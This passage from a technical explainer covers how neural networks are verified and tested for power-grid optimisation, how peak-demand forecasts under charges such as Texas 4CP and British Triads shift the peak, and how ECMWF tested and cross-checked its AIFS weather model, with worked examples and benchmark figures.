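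The bound depends on the network's weights, so training can push it down:

loss = prediction error + violations on the training examples + Λ × average bound on the worst violations

The number Λ sets the weight given to the worst case. After training, the researchers ran a slower and tighter check, with a time limit of 100 or 300 seconds depending on the grid.

They used four standard test grids with 57 to 793 buses and let each load vary between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. The table gives the verified bounds for a network that predicts the voltage at every bus. Line flows and generator outputs are then calculated from these voltages with simple formulas. In each cell, the first number is for ordinary training and the second is for training with the worst-case term. Violations are in "per unit", where a voltage of 1 is the grid's normal voltage.

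| Buses | Line flow | Voltage | Generator output | Training time, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 10.96 → 0.00 | 3.44 → 0.13 | 68.89 → 0.73 | 1.39 → 1.55 |
| 118 | 8.25 → 0.61 | 1.32 → 0.38 | 70.98 → 2.32 | 1.33 → 1.51 |
| 300 | 5.28 → 0.71 | 2.73 → 0.37 | 171.85 → 17.20 | 5.94 → 7.95 |
| 793 | 38.33 → 2.12 | 53.0 → 0.35 | 3,820 → 4.66 | 19.88 → 28.32 |

The improvement looks very large and training takes at most 42% longer, but only the line flows on the smallest grid were free of violations. Grids usually keep voltages within about 10% of normal, so a bound that allows 35% beyond the limit would not reassure an operator.

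Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that the large "before" figures are also due in large part to loose bounds, because the check ran out of time. On the 793-bus grid, the worst voltage violation among 5,000 test cases was 0.01 with ordinary training and 0.05 with the worst-case term. Across all four grids and four kinds of limit, the worst violation seen in testing stayed the same or rose in 11 of 16 comparisons. Adding the worst-case term clearly made the neural networks easier to verify, but there is much less evidence that it made them safer for typical electricity demands.

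The guarantee also does not cover demand above the nominal level, which a heatwave could cause. It applies to only one fixed grid, because the formulas that turn voltages into flows contain the data for every line. A single open line therefore invalidates the guarantee.

The predicted voltages also imply a demand at each bus, which may differ from the real demand. On the 793-bus grid, the network trained with the worst-case term matched 98.7% of active demand across the whole system but only 84.9% at individual loads, down from 89.5% with ordinary training. The loads will draw their actual demand, so the real line flows will differ from the ones the researchers verified.

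Giraud and colleagues also tested a design that avoids this gap. The network predicts only generator settings and a power-flow solver computes the rest, so power balances exactly. But their method can't carry bounds through the solver, so the line flows have no guarantee. With the new training, this design's worst line violation in tests on the 300-bus grid rose from 1.20 to 1.77.

### Penalties on larger grids

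Engineers can also penalise violations on the training examples alone, which gives no guarantee but works on much larger grids. Li and colleagues, at the Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories, compared training on squared error with a method called the augmented Lagrangian. For a single power-balance mismatch r, its loss is

loss = squared error + λ × r + (ρ/2) × r²

The training program periodically adds ρ × r to λ, so the penalty for a persistent mismatch keeps growing. On a 2,000-bus grid, this cut the total violation about 19-fold, but training took 2.4 times as long and the prediction error was 32% higher.

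The team then trained networks of the same size on eight grids with 30 to 10,000 buses. With squared error alone, the violation per bus grew as the number of buses to the power 1.20, which means it is about 16 times larger on a grid with ten times as many buses. Adding penalties lowered the power to 0.51, so the same increase in grid size makes the violation per bus about 3 times larger.

Most of that benefit came from better power balance. For overloaded lines, the exponent fell only from 1.23 to 1.07, so a tenfold larger grid still meant about 12 times the violation. Li and colleagues conclude that large grids still need a repair step or a conventional solver after the neural network. Every grid had a training budget of 15,000 cases, so more data might improve results for the largest ones.

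### When a line opens or a generator fails

Suppose two parallel lines each carry 60 MW and have a limit of 100 MW. If one opens, the other has to carry 120 MW, although demand has not changed. The networks that Giraud and colleagues trained take only demand as input, so they would give the same answer before and after the line opened. When a generator fails, other generators have to replace its output, which changes flows on lines far away.

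Newer designs take the grid's layout as input. A graph neural network represents buses and generators as points, with power lines as the links between them, and passes information along those links. When a line opens, engineers can delete its link. The network then receives the correct layout, but that layout may be unlike any in its training data.

GENCO, from IBM Research, Hydro-Québec and several universities, is a network of this kind. After each internal step, it calculates the power imbalance at every bus and uses it to correct its next estimate. In *GENCO*, Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues (2026) trained the network on a 2,000-bus Texas grid with up to two components out of service, then tested it with as many as 20 removed. Its typical error grew gradually as more components were removed. With one missing, its median error in power balance was 2.85 times lower than the DC approximation's,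 and with 20 missing it was still 1.5 times lower. With ten missing, the imbalance was below 1% of a bus's net power at 84% of buses, compared with 69% for the DC approximation.

GENCO did much worse on a completely new grid. A version trained on many other grids had an average mismatch of 11.1 MW per bus on a standard 118-bus grid, compared with 2.3 MW for the DC approximation. That version needed about 1,000 solved cases from the 118-bus grid to do better than the approximation.

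Puech and colleagues also tested GENCO on real data from Hydro-Québec's transmission network, which they simplified to about 1,200 buses. The task was power flow, so GENCO did not have to choose any generator settings. It trained first on simulated cases and then on 15,000 real snapshots of the network, drawn from a set taken every half hour of 2024. On 1,702 other snapshots from that set, its average mismatch in active power was 3.36 MW per bus, slightly worse than the DC approximation's 2.90 MW. On simulated data for the same network, GENCO's mismatch was only 1.1 MW, against 2.89 MW for the approximation, so the simulated test overstated how well GENCO would do on real data. GENCO does provide the voltages and reactive power that the DC approximation lacks. Because all the snapshots came from 2024, the test does not cover lines and power plants that the company adds later.

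### GridSFM and its feasibility verdict

In May 2026, Microsoft introduced GridSFM, a single neural network designed to work on many power grids (Microsoft Research, *GridSFM*, 2026). Microsoft Research says it trained the model on more than half a million cases built from about 200 grid layouts. Demand ranged from 0.8 to 1.5 times normal, and 30% of cases had one to three components out of service. About half the cases had no solution, so that GridSFM could learn to give a feasibility verdict, a judgement on whether any settings can meet demand within the grid's limits.

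In September, Bhan and colleagues described a redesigned version trained on 54 grids. Its cost error was 2.45% under new conditions on those grids. They also tested it on a 10,000-bus grid it had not been trained on, using its answers to 100 cases as starting points for a conventional solver. The solver did not reach a solution in any of the cases. After they trained the model further on 100 solved cases from that grid, the solver succeeded every time.

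*Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour, 2026) independently tested Microsoft's open version on 500 cases for each of two synthetic grids, a 2,000-bus grid for Texas and a 500-bus grid for South Carolina. The last column of the table gives the median, over all cases, of the largest mismatch at any bus in each case.

| Grid | Extra training cases | Median cost error | Cases with an overloaded line | Largest mismatch at a bus |
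|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0 | 5.36% | 100% | 648 MW |
| Texas | 100 | 0.44% | 24% | 89 MW |
| Texas | 1,000 | 1.36% | 18% | 56 MW |
| South Carolina | 0 | 46.0% | 100% | 325 MW |
| South Carolina | 100 | 8.56% | 100% | 59 MW |
| South Carolina | 1,000 | 1.08% | 100% | 56 MW |

The Texas version with the smallest cost error still overloaded a line in about a quarter of cases, and its answers typically left one bus with 89 MW too much or too little. The test behind the South Carolina figure of 100% was somewhat strict, because it counted any overload above 0.1%, and one of the three conventional solvers also exceeded that in 99% of cases. But strictness doesn't explain the power mismatches, since the other two solvers balanced power at every bus to within 0.001 MW.

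The feasibility predictions were not usable either. On South Carolina, the untrained version classified all 500 cases as infeasible, although a conventional solver found solutions to 488 of them. After training on 100 or 1,000 extra cases, it classified none as infeasible and so missed all 12 on which the solver had failed. On Texas, it never classified a case as infeasible, but the solver had failed on only two cases there. Solver failure is only an approximate label for infeasibility, because a solver can fail on a case that has a solution.

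### Screening, starting a solver and checking the answer

Engineers can still gain from such networks if they don't use the answers directly. One option is screening. The neural network calculates the effect of every possible outage, and a conventional solver recalculates only the cases that look dangerous. Puech and colleagues propose this for GENCO, whose smallest version was about 28 times as fast as an exact power-flow solver on a 2,000-bus grid. They let the conventional solver use many processor cores at once, which most earlier speed comparisons did not. As a share of the time for solving everything exactly, screening takes

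1/28 + share of cases rechecked

If engineers recheck 10% of cases, the whole job is about 7 times faster. If they recheck 1%, it is about 22 times faster.

As with climate scenarios, the danger in screening is that the neural network wrongly rules out a case. For lines loaded to between 100% and 110% of their limit, GENCO's average error was only 0.4% of the limit. But that figure comes from its largest version, and the 28-fold speed-up comes from the smallest. On another set of tests, the worst power-balance errors were several times the average power at a bus. Engineers can reduce the risk by also rechecking lines the network predicts are just below their limits, cases where its answer doesn't balance power, and a random sample of the rest.

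A conventional solver can also start from the neural network's answer, which engineers call a warm start. The solver still enforces every limit, so a poor guess slows the solver but doesn't lead to unsafe settings. The time saved varies widely. Bhan and colleagues needed 7.6 times fewer solver steps on a Texas grid and 3.3 times fewer on the 10,000-bus grid, but saved almost nothing on a 6,470-bus grid. On the Texas grid, starting from the DC approximation already reduced the steps fourfold.

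Kemabonta and colleagues measured smaller gains. With 1,000 extra training cases, GridSFM made the solver 1.55 times as fast on South Carolina and 1.12 times as fast on Texas, though the Texas difference could be chance. Without extra training, it made the solver almost four times slower on South Carolina. These figures exclude the time GridSFM needs to produce its guess. On Texas, the median solving time fell from 6.6 to 5.7 seconds, but producing the guess took about 1.3 seconds on an ordinary processor, which cancels the gain. On these cases, even starting from the correct answer made the solver only 1.17 times as fast, so there was little time to save. The cases that Bhan and colleagues used were probably harder. A control room would need a time limit and a backup plan, because one warm-started run on Texas took more than two minutes.

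The third option is to keep only the generator settings from the neural network and calculate everything else with the exact power-flow equations. These are usually solved with Newton's method, which repeatedly divides the remaining mismatch by the slope of the equation to correct its estimate. For example, if a line with b = 5 has to deliver 1 unit of power (100 MW) and both voltages are 1, the angle θ must satisfy 5 sin θ = 1.

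1. At θ = 0, the mismatch is 1 and the slope is 5, so the next guess is 1/5 = 0.2. This is also the DC approximation's answer.
2. At θ = 0.2, the line delivers 0.9933 units, so 0.67 MW is still missing. Dividing the mismatch by the new slope gives θ = 0.20136.
3. The mismatch is now about 0.0001 MW, and the calculation can stop.

On a real grid, the same method solves for thousands of voltages and angles together. The program then compares every voltage and line flow with its limit. This check would reveal the overload in network B's plan, because the line's calculated flow would be 110 MW and its limit is 100 MW. In the tests by Giraud and colleagues, predicting the settings and then solving the power flow was 40 to 140 times faster than solving the whole optimisation problem conventionally.

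A check can reject a bad plan but doesn't supply a better one, so Bhan and colleagues use a solver to find the nearest settings that satisfy all the limits. This is easier than finding the cheapest ones. On the 10,000-bus grid, it took 6.4 times fewer steps than full optimisation and gave plans that cost 0.57% more than the solver's best. On the 6,470-bus grid, the plans cost 2% more.

When an operator is about to approve settings, the exact check or a warm-started solver is much safer than the neural network's answer. Screening is better suited to planning studies, where engineers have too many cases to solve exactly. Settings that pass the exact check may still fail if a line opens a minute later, so the program has to repeat the check for each likely outage. The exact check also depends on accurate grid data. If the control room's records list an open line as closed, settings that would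 overload the real grid can pass the check.

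## Forecasts of peak electricity demand that move the peak

Electricity demand on a grid's busiest days depends partly on forecasts of it, although power-flow software takes demand as given. Large customers in Texas pay for the transmission grid according to how much they use in the few intervals when the whole grid is busiest, and most of the equivalent British charge worked the same way until 2023. Customers therefore buy forecasts of those intervals and cut their use when a peak seems likely, which can lower the peak or move it to another time.

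### Charges that depend on a few intervals

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state. It bases a large customer's yearly transmission bill on the customer's use during four intervals of the previous year, the 15 minutes of highest grid demand in each month from June to September. This charge is called 4CP, for "four coincident peaks". The 2025 rate was $68.55 per kilowatt, according to a consultants' report presented to ERCOT's board in *Strategic Discussion on Resource Adequacy and the Role of Demand Response* (Collins, 2026). A factory that averaged 10 MW over the four intervals would owe $685,500. For each megawatt it switched off during one interval, it would save a quarter of the annual rate, or about $17,100.

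The British intervals, called Triads, are the three half-hours of highest demand between November and February, at least ten clear days apart. National Grid, which then ran the system, did not forecast them and identified them only after the winter. It wanted customers to use less electricity whenever a peak was possible, so it would need to build less network.

Customers in both places have to decide whether to cut their demand before they know which intervals count. The cost-loss rule explains why they cut so often. If a factory loses $500 of profit for each megawatt it switches off for an hour, shutting down saves money on average whenever the chance of a charged peak is above 500/17,100, or about 3%. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Coincident Peak Pricing in Electricity Markets*, cite research on a similar charge in Ontario, where customers had to cut ten or more times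 to avoid certain peaks even with the best forecasts. Ten one-hour shutdowns would cost this factory $5,000 per megawatt, far less than the $17,100 it would lose by missing one peak.

### Which forecasts use machine learning

Some of these forecasts come from neural networks. Mesa-Jiménez, Stokes and colleagues predicted demand with a network that carries memory from one time step to the next, then used a moving average to pick out likely Triads. They report an average error of about 1.6%. On a British winter peak of 45,000 MW, that is about 700 MW, as large as the gap between the highest and second-highest Triads of winter 2021/22. A good demand forecast can therefore still lead a customer to pick the wrong half-hour. Dowling and Zhang (2019), in *Mitigation of Coincident Peak Charges via Approximate Dynamic Programming*, trained a network to decide when a customer should cut its use. Companies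 also sell such services, and GridBeyond's *Triads announced* advertises an "AI-powered" platform.

Other methods are simpler. The data company Grid Status estimates the Texas peaks by subtracting items that the charge leaves out, mainly battery charging, from ERCOT's live demand figures. In Britain, the operator's forecasters added the expected Triad response to their demand forecast by hand. As with epidemic forecasts, the feedback is the same whichever method produces the warning.

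### One afternoon, step by step

Suppose demand on a hot day would be 100 units from 4 to 5 p.m. and 98 units from 5 to 6 p.m. if nobody reacted to a forecast.

1. In the morning, a forecaster correctly predicts both numbers and sends customers an alert for the first hour.
2. Customers switch off 5 units in that hour, so demand is 95.
3. They switch back on at 5 p.m., and demand in the second hour is 98. This is now the day's peak.
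4. If no later day is higher, the operator charges customers for their use in the second hour, when they were running normally.

The forecast now looks wrong because it put the peak an hour too early and 2 units too high. Customers who followed it save nothing, but the peak is 2 units lower than it would have been without the alert.

An alert for the second hour would also have failed, because demand would have been 100 in the first hour and 93 in the second, leaving the peak in the first. No alert for a single hour can come true here, so there is no stable forecast like the one in the epidemic example. The forecaster could instead send different alerts to different customers, so that they switch off 3.5 units in the first hour and 1.5 in the second, which would make demand 96.5 in both. Customers could also switch off all 5 units for both hours, which would lower the peak to 95 but double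 their lost production.

The example assumes that the 5 units of use disappear. If customers instead postpone all 5 units to the second hour, demand in that hour is 103, and the forecast has raised the peak by 3 units. Postponing more than 2 units makes the peak higher than it would have been without a forecast.

Something similar happened in Texas in June 2024, but over several days. According to Grid Status' *ERCOT's 4CP Summer Demand Roller Coaster Takes Off as Storage Flips Outcomes*, large customers cut their use on Thursday 27 June, when they expected the month's peak. The peak interval used to set their charges came at 5:45 p.m. on Sunday 30 June, when nearly all of them were running normally, and demand was 230 MW above Thursday's peak. For a 100 MW site, that interval was worth about $1.7 million.

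Batteries also contributed, because the charge is calculated without counting the power they draw. They were drawing more than 500 MW in the expected interval and only 63 MW on the Sunday, so counting it would probably have put the peak on the Thursday. The peak would probably also have fallen on the Thursday if large customers had operated normally that day, since a few Bitcoin-mining sites were each big enough to close a 230 MW gap.

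### Measuring a cut that nobody metered

A meter records what a customer used, so the size of a cut always depends on an estimate of what the customer would have used otherwise. Engineers call this estimate a baseline. ERCOT's *Demand Response Baseline Methodologies* (2024) describes the general calculation:

reduction = baseline − metered use

If a factory would have used 10 MW and its meter shows 4 MW, it cut 6 MW. The 10 MW is an estimate, called a baseline, and is often based on the customer's use on similar days without a demand-response event. This method is hard to use for peak charges, because customers cut on most very hot days and the days left for comparison are cooler.

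Lew (2024) reports in *Plant retirement planning solutions* that ERCOT analyzed peak and near-peak days from 2014 to 2022 and estimated the voluntary reduction at 3,000 to 4,500 MW. The 2023 summer peaks averaged about 83,600 MW, so the example's figure of 5 units in 100 is realistic.

Comparing electricity use before and during an event is simpler, but it doesn't separate the possible causes of a change. ESIG, a group that studies energy systems, reports that crypto-mining sites in Texas used 1,800 MW earlier in the day on 20 June 2023 and 400 MW at 4:30 p.m. But the wholesale price at 4:30 was close to $5,000 per megawatt-hour, and many miners would have switched off for that reason alone.

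The British operator estimated the national response from the shape of the day's demand curve, using a procedure Caplin describes in *Customer Demand Management*. Forecasters took a similar day without Triad avoidance, allowed for small wind and solar generators, and moved its curve up or down until it matched the new day outside the peak. Suppose demand was 44,000 MW at 3 p.m. and 47,000 MW at 5:30 p.m. on the old day, and 45,000 MW and 46,500 MW at those times on the new day. Moving the old curve up by 1,000 MW gives an expected peak of 48,000 MW and an estimated response of 1,500 MW. The forecasters then made a judgement, labelled "Art not science!" on Caplin's slide, by combining this estimate with the error of their demand model.

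The table gives the estimates for two winters from the 2020 and 2022 editions of National Grid ESO's *Winter Review and Consultation*.

| Winter | Largest response on any day | Response in the three Triads |
|---|---|---|
| 2019/20 | 2,300 MW | 1,300, 2,000 and 900 MW |
| 2021/22 | 1,300 MW | 0, 0 and 400 MW |

The zeros are consistent with customers still responding. A half-hour in which customers cut 1,300 MW is less likely to be among the three highest, so the Triads tend to fall when customers cut little. Measuring the response only in the Triads would therefore underestimate it. The operator's estimates can also miss small cuts, because they do not use customers' own data. GridBeyond says that it forecast all three Triads that winter and that its clients cut their use in them.

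### Retraining on the altered demand

The next forecasting model may train on the metered demand of 95 and 98, with no record that customers had switched anything off. Suppose the same weather comes back every year and the forecaster always retrains on the latest year:

| Year | Forecast for the two hours | Alert | Metered demand | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 98 | first hour | 95, 98 | 98, second hour |
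| 2 | 95, 98 | second hour | 100, 93 | 100, first hour |
| 3 | 100, 93 | first hour | 95, 98 | 98, second hour |

The alert names the wrong hour every year, and in the second year it doesn't lower the peak at all. A model trained on the average of all past years would still switch between the two hours, in the long run naming the first in about 70% of years and the second in the rest. Real weather varies too much to produce such a regular pattern, but a model trained on days with large cuts will still underestimate what demand would be without them.

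Retraining does little harm when the response is the same every day. Britain's local networks had a separate "Red Zone" charge at fixed times, typically from 4 to 7:30 p.m. on weekdays. Caplin explains that the operator could not see how customers responded to this charge, and left their response in the three or four years of demand patterns that its model learned. Customers knew the hours in advance, so a new forecast could not change what they did. The method assumed that behaviour changed little from year to year, and would have failed if the charge had suddenly ended.

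### When customers follow the same forecast

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues simulated how a shared forecast would change the demand curve on Texas's peak day in 2023. They assumed 5,000 MW of flexible demand that customers could shift within the day but not reduce overall. A provider ranked the eight intervals most likely to be the peak. Customers shut down completely in the top two, halved their use in the third, and halved it in three of the other five, chosen at random. They moved that use to the cheapest intervals, where they could go up to 20% above their normal level.

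When the provider ranked intervals by the demand expected if customers did not respond, the original peak fell but new peaks appeared beside it. A second provider simulated how customers would respond to that ranking, then ranked intervals by the demand expected after that response. The peak fell most when some customers followed one provider and the rest followed the other, because the two groups then cut their demand at different times.

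The researchers also ran a version without providers, in which customers watched each other and revised their plans during the day. Customers who reacted only to the others' latest plans lowered the peak by 2.15% on average, and in the worst case raised it by 1.08%, or roughly 900 MW. Customers who reacted to the average of the others' past plans lowered the peak by 5.53%. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest that grid operators publish smoothed probabilities for each interval.

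These percentages are less reliable than the mechanism. The simulation starts from metered demand on a real peak day and assumes that customers' actual cuts had little effect on the shape of that demand. This is doubtful, because ERCOT estimates that customers cut 3,000 to 4,500 MW on such days, nearly as much as the 5,000 MW that the simulated customers control.

### Forecasting with and without the response

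Recording the response separately solves the retraining problem. If metered demand is 95 units and the recorded cut is 5, the forecaster can add them and train one model on the restored demand of 100 and 98. A second model predicts how customers will react to an alert. Together, the models forecast 100 and 98 without a response, and 95 and 98 with one.

The British operator's winter outlook forecast peak demand assuming no Triad avoidance. For the next day, according to Caplin, forecasters first estimated avoidance at 5 p.m., included an updated estimate in the reports published from 9 p.m., and revised it in the morning after seeing the Triad warnings that customers had received. The operator, now called NESO, has published *Day Ahead Half Hourly Demand Forecast Performance*, which lists each forecast beside the actual demand and the adjustment for avoidance.

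In Texas, ERCOT's *Demand Response Data Definitions and Technical Specifications* (2026) requires electricity retailers to report each October on their demand-response events, including those from four coincident peak (4CP) programmes. These reports can miss the many large customers who cut their demand on their own.

Only the forecast that includes customers' response can be checked directly against metered demand. Checking the forecast without the response depends on a good estimate of how much customers cut. In the example, if the forecaster records a cut of 2 units instead of 5, the restored demand in the first hour is 97 instead of 100, and the retrained model still predicts the peak in the wrong hour. Withholding alerts from a few randomly chosen customers would give a better estimate, but few would volunteer to risk a charge of up to $17,100 per megawatt.

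### Whether the lower peak is worth having

An operator scheduling power stations needs a forecast that includes customers' response, because an error of 4,000 MW could leave several large plants running unnecessarily. Someone judging the charge should compare the actual peak with an estimate of the peak without that response. Caplin's review of one winter reports that forecasting was harder that year and peak loads were lower, so the same cuts in demand that made the forecasts less accurate also lowered the peak, as the charge was meant to do.

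Lower peaks are useful if they let the operator avoid building lines, but they do not reduce the cost of lines that already exist. *Gaming on Coincident Peak Shaving* (2025) estimates that Texas customers paid about $5.6 billion under 4CP for 2023. When a data centre avoids its share of a fixed total, other customers pay that share, including households that cannot easily switch off.

The Texas cuts also often come at the wrong time to prevent a power shortage. If demand is 80,000 MW at 5 p.m. and solar and wind supply 25,000 MW, other power sources must provide 55,000 MW. At 9 p.m. demand may be 72,000 MW, but with 10,000 MW of wind and no sun, the other sources must provide 62,000 MW. Collins concludes that 4CP produces large cuts at the summer demand peaks but not at the times when the system is under most stress, which include evenings and months outside summer.

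### Reform in Britain and Texas

Britain moved most of the transmission charge into fixed bands, which a customer cannot reduce by switching off for half an hour. Drax's *The end of the Triads* explains that a small part, about 3% of the total cost, still depends on location and on use in the Triads, and since April 2023 this part cannot fall below zero. NESO still published Triads for winter 2025/26. The reform removed most of the reason to follow peak forecasts and cut use at the peak. A model trained on pre-reform demand would now tend to predict winter peaks that are too low, unless its developers had added the old cuts back into the training data.

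Texas is still reviewing its 4CP charge under Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law that requires the state's utility commission to evaluate 4CP and amend its rules by 31 December 2026. K&L Gates' *Request for Comments on Texas PUCT Draft Report Regarding Transmission Cost Recovery* (2026) describes the first stage of the review, which began in August 2025 and led to a draft report in March 2026. In July the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2026) proposed new rules in its *Proposal for Publication of Amendments*, with comments due by 11 August. The proposal would base the charge on the highest half-hour of each month instead of the four summer peaks. Large new customers would also owe a minimum charge for 20 years, however little electricity they used at the peaks.

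At the 2025 rate, avoiding one of twelve peaks would save about $5,700 per megawatt instead of $17,100. The factory that loses $500 an hour would shut down only if the chance of a peak was above 9%, up from 3% now, but it would have to watch the forecasts all year. The minimum charge would further weaken the incentive for the customers it covers. The proposal would still define peaks by total demand, so it would not reward a cut after sunset on a summer evening when the grid is short of power, unless total demand also peaked then.

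## Testing and cross-checking AI weather forecasts before use

A weather forecast does not change the weather, whereas a forecast of peak electricity demand can move the peak. A weather service can therefore test a new AI model on past weather and then run it beside an established model before anyone relies on it. ECMWF tested its AI system, AIFS, this way and still runs it beside its physics-based model. The second model is a good check only if the two rarely fail together, and ECMWF's two systems have a lot in common. In India, researchers tested AI models for one decision, when to plant, before the government sent forecasts to about 38 million farmers.

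### How ECMWF introduced AIFS

ECMWF launched AIFS in October 2023, and in June 2024 it was still running "in experimental mode", according to *AIFS*. The single forecast became operational in February 2025, and an ensemble of 51 forecasts followed on 1 July. Version 2 replaced both on 12 May 2026.

Soon after its first operational release, AIFS began repeatedly predicting rain under clear skies and high pressure at certain points, such as one in the English Fens and one in southern Mongolia. The false rain was usually 1 or 2 millimetres a day but sometimes 25. Pinnington (2026), in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*, calls this "rain pox" and traces it to soil moisture. Rain wets the soil, so the two go together in the training data, and AIFS had learned to predict rain partly from wet soil. ECMWF then upgraded its physics-based system,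 which changed the soil moisture in AIFS's starting conditions and triggered the false rain. The climate emulator ACE2 made a similar mistake with sea temperature and carbon dioxide.

ECMWF corrected the soil moisture in the physics-based system in May 2025. In July it released a version of AIFS trained with one-hundredth of the previous weight on soil moisture, which removed the false rain. According to ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues*, the repaired model was about as skilful overall as the faulty one, so average scores would have been a poor way to find this fault.

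The next big upgrade to the physics-based system caused a different problem. ECMWF's *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) reports that when engineers started the old AIFS from the new system's analysis, its errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%. Engineers therefore further trained version 2 on about five and a half months of trial data from the new system, and ECMWF switched both systems on the same day. This removed the problem except for a small loss of accuracy in Arctic temperatures, which probably occurred because the trial data included only one winter month. Users could try the new forecasts for about four weeks before the switch.

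### What users are told when the models disagree

ECMWF publishes lists of known faults in AIFS's single and ensemble forecasts. The single forecast is too smooth, and its winds around cyclones are too weak. It has occasionally predicted rain without cloud, because nothing in the network forces the two to be consistent. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* describes false pressures and temperatures over high mountains, particularly after day 10, and an ensemble spread that is too wide. Some of these faults are in version 1, and version 2 was partly meant to fix them.

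When the AI and physics-based forecasts differ, ECMWF leaves the choice to its users. Florian Pappenberger, its director of forecasts when the ensemble launched, said users "decide what best suits their needs" (ECMWF (2025)). The general advice in ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide* is to question results from many sources instead of simply following a model, and to avoid sudden reversals.

According to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, the AI ensemble generally beats physics-based forecasts on temperature extremes, but it shows some windstorms as weaker than the physics-based ensemble does. In *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, Lang and Magnusson report that the physics-based ensemble was too cool for the French heatwave of 30 April 2025 even a day ahead, while the AI ensemble was closer. In *Machine Learning in NWP*, Magnusson (2025) found that AIFS underestimated the strongest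 winds of Storm Amy in October 2025.

A forecaster can give more weight to AIFS for heat and to the physics-based model for a storm's peak wind. Always favouring the physics-based model would have made the forecast for Hurricane Isaias worse, because the AI models were right about its track and timing.

### How independent the second model is

ECMWF's physics-based system helps produce both the training data and the starting conditions for AIFS. The AI ensemble uses the same variations in starting conditions as the physics-based one. The two systems then compute the weather differently, so they can share an error in the starting conditions without sharing, for example, an error in how clouds form.

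Suppose that each model fails on 10% of days. If r is the correlation between their failures, the chance that both fail on the same day is

P(both fail) = 0.1² + r × 0.1 × 0.9

This is 1% when r = 0 and 5.5% when r = 0.5. The table also shows how much confidence agreement between forecasts justifies, assuming that two failed forecasts look alike and that a failed forecast never resembles a good one.

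| | Independent failures | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models fail | 1% | 5.5% |
| Exactly one fails | 18% | 9% |
| Both are right | 81% | 85.5% |
| Chance of failure when the models agree | 1.2% | 6.0% |

A forecaster with one model has a 10% chance of getting a failed forecast. If an independent second model agrees, that chance falls to 1.2%, but if the second model's errors are correlated with the first's, agreement lowers it only to 6%. Correlated models also agree more often, on 91% of days instead of 82%, which makes them seem more reliable than they are.

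A weather service can estimate the correlation between two models' failures from its records. If each model failed in 20 of 200 past cases and both failed in 11 of them, the correlation is 0.5. The service should count the kinds of failure that matter to its users, since two models may fail separately on ordinary rain but together on hurricanes. For rare events, there may be too few past cases to estimate the correlation well.

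Checking a forecast against more AI models doesn't necessarily help, because the models may share the same errors. Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan note in *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0* that the vast majority of AI weather systems depend on ERA5 and ECMWF's analyses for training and starting conditions. ECMWF used to run four outside models every day for comparison, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, but stopped when it introduced version 2 of AIFS (ECMWF (2026)). Forecasters lost some variety as a result, though probably less than if the four models had been independent checks.

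The data used to score the models can also bias the comparison. Lang and Magnusson found that the AI ensemble could look worse than the physics-based one in the first days of a forecast when they checked both against the physics-based system's own analyses. The difference disappeared when they checked both against measurements from weather stations and balloons.

### Forecasts made directly from observations

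ECMWF is also developing a network that does not need the physics-based analysis. Engineers train it on past observations from satellites, weather stations and other instruments to predict future ones. It starts from the latest measurements, so it could also allow earlier warnings. Pinnington reports that successive versions became more skilful during 2025.

A neural network that takes observations directly would be a more independent check. ECMWF's analysis system rejects observations that contradict its short-range forecast, and according to the user guide, this can exclude good data, such as readings from a buoy near a hurricane. The physics-based model and AIFS would then both start from the same wrong analysis of the storm. A network that uses the buoy's readings directly could produce a different forecast. But a broken buoy could also introduce errors into that forecast, and all three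 systems depend on many of the same satellites.

A less accurate model can be the better check if it is more independent. Suppose the observation-based model fails on 20% of days, independently of the physics-based model. Both then fail on 2% of days, compared with 5.5% for the two correlated models above. However, forecasters have more disagreements to investigate, because exactly one model fails on 26% of days instead of 9%.

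### Disagreement, spread and unusual inputs

Even large errors raise no alarm if both models share them. Each forecast can be written as

forecast = truth + shared error + own error

The difference between two models' forecasts reflects only the errors they don't share. If faulty starting conditions lower both forecasts by 4 °C on a day that reaches 42 °C, the models might predict 38.2 and 37.9 °C, and a forecaster would see close agreement.

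The spread of the AIFS ensemble also doesn't reveal errors that its network has learned, because all members use that network and would repeat them.

A wide spread can also be a false alarm. In June 2025, the AI ensemble's temperature forecasts for the southern Andes had a spread of 8 to 14 °C at a pressure level that lies underground there. Version 1 also has too much spread in general, probably because, as Lang and Magnusson suggest, ECMWF chose the size of the starting variations to suit the physics-based model, which has larger errors.

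An unusual-input detector instead compares today's starting conditions with the training data. A standard measure, the Mahalanobis distance, takes into account which values normally occur together. For two variables x and y, measured in standard deviations from their averages and with correlation c, it is

distance = √[(x² − 2cxy + y²) / (1 − c²)]

Suppose recent rain and soil moisture have a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, their Mahalanobis distance from the average is 1.5, which is ordinary. If soil moisture is 1.5 above average and recent rain is 1.5 below, the distance is 6.7, although neither value is unusual by itself. A detector that uses this distance might have flagged the change in soil moisture that triggered the false rain.

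A detector that flags unusual inputs would not have caught the failure of the FourCastNet networks trained without strong cyclones. A weak tropical storm is an ordinary input for these networks, and the error comes later, when they fail to predict that it will strengthen. Unusual inputs also don't always lead to bad forecasts. AIFS accurately predicted the Gulf Coast snowstorm of January 2025 four days ahead, according to Pinnington and colleagues, though such snow comes only about once a century. A detector is therefore better used to call in a forecaster than to reject the forecast automatically.

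### Intervals with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into an interval that contains the outcome with a chosen probability. For a 90% interval around a temperature forecast, it works like this:

1. Take 99 past forecasts for days the model did not train on, and record the size of each error.
2. Sort the errors and find the 90th smallest, say 2.5 °C.
3. Publish each new forecast with a margin of 2.5 °C on both sides. A forecast of 30 °C becomes 27.5 to 32.5 °C.

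Adding the new day's error to the 99 past errors gives 100. If the new day resembles the past ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so there is a 90% chance that it is among the 90 smallest. This holds regardless of how the network works internally. The method can also account for an error that two models share, because it compares forecasts with what happened instead of with each other, but only if that error also occurred in the past cases.

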